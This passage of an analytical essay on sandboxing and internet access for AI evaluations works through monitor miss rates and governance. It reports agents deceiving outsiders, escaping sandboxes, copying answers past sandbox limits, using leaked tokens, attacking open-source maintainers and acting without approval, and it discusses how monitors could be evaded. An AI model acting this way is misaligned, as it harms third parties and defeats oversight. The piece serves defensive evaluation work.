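Suppose the person approving the test will accept a 5% chance instead. The probability of a missed attempt in each run must then fall to 1 − 0.95^(1/200), which is about 0.000256. Dividing by the 8% attempt rate gives a permitted miss rate of 0.32%, so the monitor must stop about 99.7% of attempts.

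Improving the monitor is only one way to lower the risk.

| Change to the example | Expected missed attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 55% |
| 50 connected runs instead of 200 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Attempts in 1% of runs | 0.1 | 10% |
| 50 connected runs, with attempts in 1% of them | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| Monitor stops 99.7% | 0.05 | 5% |
| Attempts in 21% of runs | 2.1 | 88% |

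The 1% rate is roughly what the evaluator would get if a clear prohibition reduced attempts as much as it did in AISI's replays, where 12% of attacks continued. That result came from one model in one situation, so the evaluator shouldn't count on it. Still, an evaluator who writes a clear rule and connects only the runs that need internet access might get the chance of a miss below 5% with the original monitor. The 21% in the last row is Mythos 5's rate in AISI's exercise. Approval for one model shouldn't carry over to another, because the same monitor that leaves a 55% chance of a miss at the average rate leaves an 88% chance at Mythos 5's rate.

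Demonstrating that a monitor stops 99.7% of attempts is much harder than claiming it. If the monitor misses a fraction *m* of violations, the chance that it stops all of *n* independent test violations is (1 − *m*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians consider a perfect record surprising if its chance is below 5%, so the largest *m* that would not make the record surprising satisfies (1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *m*) ≈ −3. For small *m*, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so this largest *m* is about 3/*n*.

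By the rule of three, after *n* tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A monitor that stops all 100 violations in a test may therefore still miss up to about 3% of all violations. To show that it misses no more than 0.32%, the evaluator needs about 940 test violations (3/0.0032) without a miss. If the monitor misses one, the number required rises to about 1,500.

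Evaluators have to provoke or stage these violations, preferably in a sealed sandbox with dummy services. If agents attempt them in 8% of runs, waiting for 940 attempts would take nearly 12,000 runs. The US agencies advise testing controls with both people and AI systems, but they advise using AI systems only where out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems.

The rule assumes that each test is independent and resembles the violations the monitor will face. Ten scenarios reworked 94 times each give fewer than 940 independent tests, because a monitor that catches one version of a scenario will probably catch most of the others. Even with 94 scenarios in ten versions each, and an intraclass correlation of 0.3 between versions, the 940 tests carry about as much information as 254 independent ones. The rule then shows only that the miss rate is about 1.2% or lower. At a miss rate of 1.2%,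 the chance of a miss during the 200 runs would be about 17% instead of 5%.

Independence matters during the evaluation too. If every agent uses the same trick, the monitor may stop all of them or none. At the extreme, the monitor in the example has a 95% chance of catching all 16 attempts and a 5% chance of missing all 16. The average is still 0.8 misses and the chance of any miss is 5%, which meets the target, but a failure now means 16 attacks on outsiders. Whoever approves access should ask how many misses could occur together. The evaluator can limit that number by running agents in small batches and reviewing each batch before starting the next.

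Anthropic's evidence for its new web controls suggests that current practice may fall well short of this standard. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that the company tested its detection and blocking tools on the cases it had disclosed in October, and that the tools blocked every one. With a hypothetical 20 cases, a perfect record would rule out only miss rates above about 14%. The controls were also tested on the same cases that prompted them, as was Anthropic's classifier for sandbox escapes. Anthropic has sensibly kept its restrictions on live access until it can establish that its safeguards are reliable.

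The 5% target is only an illustration. The right target depends on what a missed attempt could do, which depends on how much internet access the agent has. On the open internet, a missed attempt might put malicious code on strangers' computers. If the agent can only read a few sites, the same monitor may be good enough, because most of the attempts it misses would fail anyway.

### Would the UK AISI range pass?

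AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could fetch tools. A request for open access for that reason would fail at the third step, because preinstalled tools and a local package registry meet most of that need.

The evaluation would pass with local copies and, where those are inadequate, downloads from a short allowlist through a monitored gateway. The gateway should block uploads, account registrations and logins. CAISI has adopted something similar for its own cyber tests. An agent on this connection could not have emailed the two developers or proposed code to their project through the ordinary website. Sol could not have registered with tunnelling services outside the allowlist.

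GitHub needs particular care because it hosts both attack tools and solutions. InfoCom mentions that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the limits of a sandbox based on AISI's testing framework and copied evaluation answers from GitHub. The evaluator could download the repositories that agents request, remove any solutions and serve the copies locally. This takes staff time after each round, but the copies remain useful for later models.

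The remaining risk is that an agent breaks into the gateway or attacks a permitted site with requests that look like downloads. A model that is good at hacking may well try. Before the evaluation, the evaluator should have the model attack an isolated copy of the gateway, and should reconsider whether to permit internet access if the model gets through.

This arrangement leaves out one part of a real attack, the manipulation of people. If AISI wanted to measure that, it would have to make a separate case. Volunteers could play the targets on a private mail server, having agreed to receive deceptive messages at an unspecified time in a given month. The agents would still need no connection to anyone else.

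### Would a test of hostile web pages pass?

An evaluator can test whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page, for instance to send a password to an attacker, without giving the agent internet access. The evaluator can write the page, serve it from a machine next to the sandbox and add a second machine to act as the attacker's server. If the password arrives there, the agent has failed the test without harming anyone.

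The offline version is also a better experiment, since an agent on the live web might pass only because it never came across a well-made attack. The evaluator can include attacks that criminals currently use by saving examples and replacing their destinations with the dummy server. A request for general internet access therefore fails at the second step.

A small exception applies to agents that browse through a tool that runs on the developer's servers and may be unable to open a page on a private network. The evaluator could put the page on a public website it owns and allow the tool to visit only that site. A request for this access would be justified. Those at risk are mostly other people's AI agents that come across the page, so the hidden instruction should ask for something harmless, such as sending a made-up code word to another address the evaluator owns. The evaluator should also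 take the page down when the test ends.

### Would a study of current-events research pass?

Whether a need for current information justifies internet access depends on what "current" means. If the evaluator wants to know how well an agent answers questions about last week's news, pages saved this morning are recent enough, and the study should run offline. The case for access is stronger if the evaluator is testing whether an agent can follow a developing story, notice new reports and correct its earlier conclusions, because the pages it needs don't exist when the run begins.

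The evaluator should still consider a collection of pages that updates during the run. A separate program could save pages from selected news sites every few minutes, and the agent would search the copies. This works if the study concerns a known set of sources. If the study tests how the agent finds sources, choosing them in advance removes part of what the evaluator wants to measure, so even an updating collection can't replace internet access.

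This study would pass with read-only access to public pages for the duration of the story. Of the three, it has the strongest case for live access and the least aggressive task, but Anthropic's October cases arose from ordinary web tasks like this one. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form because the practice copy had failed to load or the model had accidentally closed it. Mythos 5 found working access tokens in a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to query the map's server directly.

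A filter that allows only requests for pages would block most form submissions, but it might miss the query to the map server, which may look like any other request for data. The gateway should therefore also refuse requests that carry access tokens, and follow shortened links to their final destination before deciding whether to allow them. The prompt should forbid submitting any form, which Haiku's instructions did not do. The gateway can save each page it delivers so that reviewers can check what the agent read and whether a claim that now looks wrong was true when the agent wrote it.

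Nobody has published how often agents go out of scope during this kind of research, and the 8% from a hacking exercise would be a poor guide. The evaluator could start with 20 runs, have a person watch them, and then ask for approval to continue. Twenty runs without an incident would still be compatible with a rate of about 14%, so they could justify a somewhat larger second batch but not an end to supervision.

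## Do access rules make tests safer, and at what cost?

A rule that evaluators must justify internet access would probably have changed AISI's July exercise, but most of the agents that attacked outsiders in the summer's tests were already supposed to be offline. Such rules also take staff time, can give developers a say in how outsiders test their models, and may keep evaluators from discovering behaviour that nobody thought to simulate. There is little evidence that the new controls work, and most of it comes from the organisations that built them.

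### Agents that nobody meant to connect

A justification rule applies only when someone asks for access, and nobody had asked for it at Irregular or OpenAI. The rule is more effective if the network enforces it. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security firm Black Duck told SC Media that evaluators should block outgoing connections by default and log every connection an agent attempts. On such a network, a misunderstanding between two companies leaves the agent offline, because someone has to add an exception before it can connect. Staff can also compare the network settings with the list of approvals to find sandboxes with internet access that nobody approved. Agents had been reaching the internet from Irregular's environment for months before anyone noticed in July, and either the logs or this comparison might have exposed the problem sooner.

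A default protects only the systems it is applied to. In April, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that included blocking all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic says this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by other firms. For those, it had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the test environment, and had usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

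An offline default also relies on the sandbox to contain the model. While testing GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI found that the model could build an attack that took over a web browser, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. Removing the internet connection gives such a model fewer ways out, but the model may still be able to break through the remaining barriers.

A rule requiring internet access to be justified can catch problems that technical checks miss. On 7 July, AISI described an exercise in which frontier models searched its research platform for misconfigurations. Such a search wouldn't necessarily flag the open internet connection in AISI's cyber tests, because AISI had chosen that setting, so someone had to question the choice itself.

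### Whether the new controls work

Anthropic says its new classifier reliably catches the behaviour seen in the company's own incidents and blocks an action before it runs. No outside organisation appears to have published a test of the classifier. An outside test should be possible, since AISI's Control Red Team has already tried to defeat the internal monitors of leading AI companies. The team described its early findings on 23 July, before Anthropic built the new classifier.

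A monitor could also become less effective if models learn to evade it. Anthropic now uses a similar classifier during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. If a model earned less reward whenever the classifier caught it, training could teach it to hide its actions instead of behaving better. Anthropic says it modified the training version to avoid creating this incentive, but it hasn't said how well the modification works.

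The evidence for clear instructions is somewhat better. MindStudio, a company that sells software for building AI agents, describes a simulated hacking test in which the rules barred Astra from certain actions, such as using the internet. Astra broke these rules in 60 of 499 runs (12%). After researchers rewrote them to be more explicit, it broke them in two of 500 runs (0.4%). MindStudio's account is second-hand, and the two versions of the test may have differed in other ways. Still, adding a sentence to a prompt takes almost no effort, and it might prevent more violations than an elaborate approval process.

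It wouldn't be enough at a commercial evaluator's scale. Two violations in 500 runs is a rate of 0.4%, which would mean about 20 violations in 5,000 runs. The sample is also small enough that the true rate could be as high as about 1.4%.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of real incidents before and after the new access rules. AISI could make one fairly quickly by repeating its July exercise, in which agents went out of scope in ten of 122 runs, under the new controls. If no agent went out of scope this time, luck would be a very unlikely explanation, because at the old rate the chance of 122 independent runs all staying in scope is less than 1 in 30,000.

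Irregular would need much longer, because it estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. By the rule of three, it would need about 30,000 runs without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000. When failures are rare, evaluators can therefore learn whether a control works much sooner by staging violations than by counting incidents.

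### What evaluators might never discover

AISI called the behaviour in its July exercise "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". The exercise showed that an agent would deceive real people, which AISI could observe only because the agent could reach them. If AISI had kept its agents offline, it might have learned this later, perhaps from an incident involving a more capable model.

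But the people the agent contacted had not agreed to take part, and AISI found out only because its network security happened to flag the traffic, which evaluators can't count on. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security firm SentinelOne, told Insurance Journal that there may be victims "we might not know about".

The exercise proved that the behaviour was possible, but AISI says it cannot tell how likely it is in other settings. Simulations are better suited to estimating this, because researchers can run the same scenario hundreds of times with different models.

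They can also reproduce much of what happened. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* summarises independent evaluations that OpenAI included in Astra's system card. Astra attacked simulated software maintainers and created fake identities, much as Mythos 5 had done on GitHub. It also sometimes asked for permission and then continued without a human's approval. So if evaluators let an agent ask a person before contacting an outsider, the network should block the action until the person answers.

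The main drawback of offline testing is therefore that evaluators are less likely to discover behavior they didn't expect. AISI published its results on Astra's supply-chain attacks two months after the July exercise, and it might not have tested for them so soon without the incident. But evaluators can also find unexpected behavior in agents' everyday use. Developers already use agents for their own work, and Anthropic now reviews records of most of its internal use of frontier agents. Those agents can also harm outsiders, but they are online to do useful work. Their records can suggest new scenarios to simulate without connecting a hacking agent to the internet.

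### Who decides for an outside evaluator

When an outside evaluator wants to connect a pre-release Claude model to the internet, Anthropic helps decide whether the risk is manageable. OpenAI has also said it will review how it assesses such requests. This creates a conflict of interest, because a developer that refuses access avoids an embarrassing incident, and an offline agent may also score lower, which makes the model look less dangerous.

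Charnock and colleagues argue for giving outside evaluators more access to models, which makes them less likely to miss dangerous abilities. Their results can also be more trustworthy, because they have no clear conflict of interest and the developer can't publish only the runs that suit it. These arguments concern access to the model, but they also apply to tools, because a developer that alone decides which tools an agent may use can influence the result without changing the model.

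The same paper recommends safeguards such as temporary accounts, agreed rules of engagement and giving evaluators only the information they need. These measures mostly protect the developer's secrets. Internet access for an agent endangers people who have no contract with either side, so an agreement between developer and evaluator can't settle whether to permit it. Leaving the decision to the evaluator doesn't guarantee safety either, since AISI itself chose the open network in July.

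Government evaluators are in a poor position to insist on their own test conditions, including how a model is sandboxed, because they can lose access to the model altogether. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot legally compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. Its access was in doubt this autumn. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. AISI said in September that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

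Several other bodies could help decide, but none is ready to rule on individual tests. The European Union already receives reports of serious incidents, but its enforcement unit has about 36 staff, according to TNW. A unit that small could set general conditions or audit some decisions, but it could hardly approve every test within a few days.

AISI has the expertise to write a standard, but it would be judging its own tests against it. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says AISI isn't seeking to mandate requirements for developers and wants to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* describes a taskforce that RUSI, a British defence think tank, has set up with experts from AI developers, evaluators and the security industry. The taskforce could bring these groups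 together, but it is mainly concerned with evaluators' access to models, and nothing suggests it can bind its members.

Until there is an independent decision-maker, disclosure would reduce the conflict of interest. Alongside the score, an evaluator could publish what access it requested, what the developer refused, and why. Readers could then judge whether the refusal protected strangers or mainly the model's reputation. This works only if the developer cannot veto publication.

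### Time and staff

Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to test both the model due for release and at least one baseline model. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most model evaluations. They warn that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods, adapt existing ones or rerun failed tests. An evaluator would need reruns to discover that an offline agent was missing a tool, so rushed tests make the case for internet access look stronger than it is.

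Staff have to do much of the work for an access rule only once per test. Suppose they spend 80 hours stocking a sandbox and writing a justification, then use the same set-up for ten models. That is eight hours per model, and they can do most of it before the first model arrives. Other checks can't start until staff have the model. If the escape test that Anthropic asks for takes 12 hours, for example, it fills a quarter of a 48-hour schedule.

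Fewer runs would free up some time. AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues an evaluation where the results are still uncertain and stops once they are precise or stable enough. Another of its tools, Transect, helps reviewers follow what an agent did and decide which parts to examine closely.

Going without controls can lead to more delay and work than setting them up in advance. A few weeks of preparation in June would have been less disruptive than AISI's pause after the July incident, which lasted about two months. Several AISI teams worked on the new controls, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI describes the result as only the first phase. OpenAI launched Astra during the pause, although AISI still tested it in simulations. Anthropic also paused outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models and, more briefly, its own evaluations.

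Access rules are hardest for small evaluators to meet. A government institute can get help from its country's cyber agency, and a large developer can reassign engineers, but a small non-profit may have to turn down the work. Strict rules could therefore leave fewer independent evaluators, all of them large or closely tied to developers. Sharing software reduces this problem. AISI has published parts of its evaluation software, and other groups could share package collections and tested network filters.

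### Empty forms and outdated approvals

An evaluator could satisfy a justification rule by copying last year's form. A written assurance can also convey little, as Irregular's public post about its incidents shows. A critic named Woodward told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". He complained that it gave no dates, no named owners for the company's corrective measures and no criteria for verifying improvements.

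A promise of "appropriate monitoring" in a justification has the same weakness if no test results support it. Organisations could show that their approvals are more than a formality by publishing how many access requests they received and how many they refused. An approver who accepts every request for a year may have received only good ones, but more likely isn't examining them closely.

Even a careful approval can become outdated quickly. AISI reports that, in its narrow set of cyber tests, the length of tasks that models can complete autonomously has been doubling every few months. If it doubles every four months, a one-year approval could, by the time it expires, cover models that complete tasks eight times as long as models could when it was granted.

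Irregular concedes that the controls may also become outdated. It believes better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like the ones in its environment, but may not be enough for stronger models. Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of Gray Swan, which tests models before release, similarly told Semafor that an evaluator can follow every best practice and still feel that "you probably need new best practices".

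A model that behaves better in one kind of test may not be safer to connect to the internet. OpenAI reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. These results can both be right, because a model may behave well on office work and badly in a hacking exercise. Evaluators should therefore base any renewal of access on evidence from the type of task the agent will attempt, and be wary of general claims that a new model is better aligned.

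### Agents that will go online anyway

Developers sell agents that browse the web, so keeping a model offline during testing may only postpone the risk until its release. A delay is still useful if the developer uses it to find problems and add protections. Conditions after release also differ from those in tests.

| Setting | Developer's misuse filters | Internet access | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
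| AISI's July exercise | Cyber filters off | Open | Break into practice networks |
| Publicly released model | On | Depends on the product and its settings | Whatever the user asks, within the developer's rules |
| Mythos 5 at approved partners | Cyber safeguards off | Depends on the partner | Mainly security work |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Whoever runs it can leave them out | Whatever that person allows | Anything |

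For publicly released models, the objection is weaker than it looks. Their misuse filters are on, and OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it flags as potentially high-risk. AISI knows of no clear sign, outside testing, of behaviour like that seen in its exercise. An agent given a difficult hacking task and an open internet connection, with its filters off, is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary customer's agent would do.

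Misuse filters don't cover everything, however. OpenAI says it needs safeguards against both people who use Astra to cause harm and unauthorised actions by the model itself, during development as well as before release. A malware filter isn't designed to stop an agent from sending the police a false tip. Detecting that requires a monitor that compares the agent's actions with what the user authorised.

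The test conditions also resemble some real uses more closely than AISI's account suggests. AISI says the models were not commercially available in the configurations it tested, but Anthropic's approved partners also use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. A partner that gives the model a hard hacking task and an unrestricted connection recreates much of AISI's exercise.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, will eventually create the same conditions for many more people. AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, attackers could soon have unfiltered agents as capable as the ones evaluators test today. Evaluators therefore need to measure accurately what models can do without filters, but they can do most of this in a closed network.

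An evaluator who wants to know how a released product will behave should test it with the filters, monitoring and tools that customers will have. Charnock and colleagues propose levels of information for developers to share, and even the lowest includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the agent's tools and permissions. With those details, the evaluator can run two separate tests, which AISI's exercise combined: a capability test with filters off in a closed network, and a test of the finished product with filters on and carefully limited web access. Neither test gives an unfiltered hacking agent open access to outsiders over the internet.
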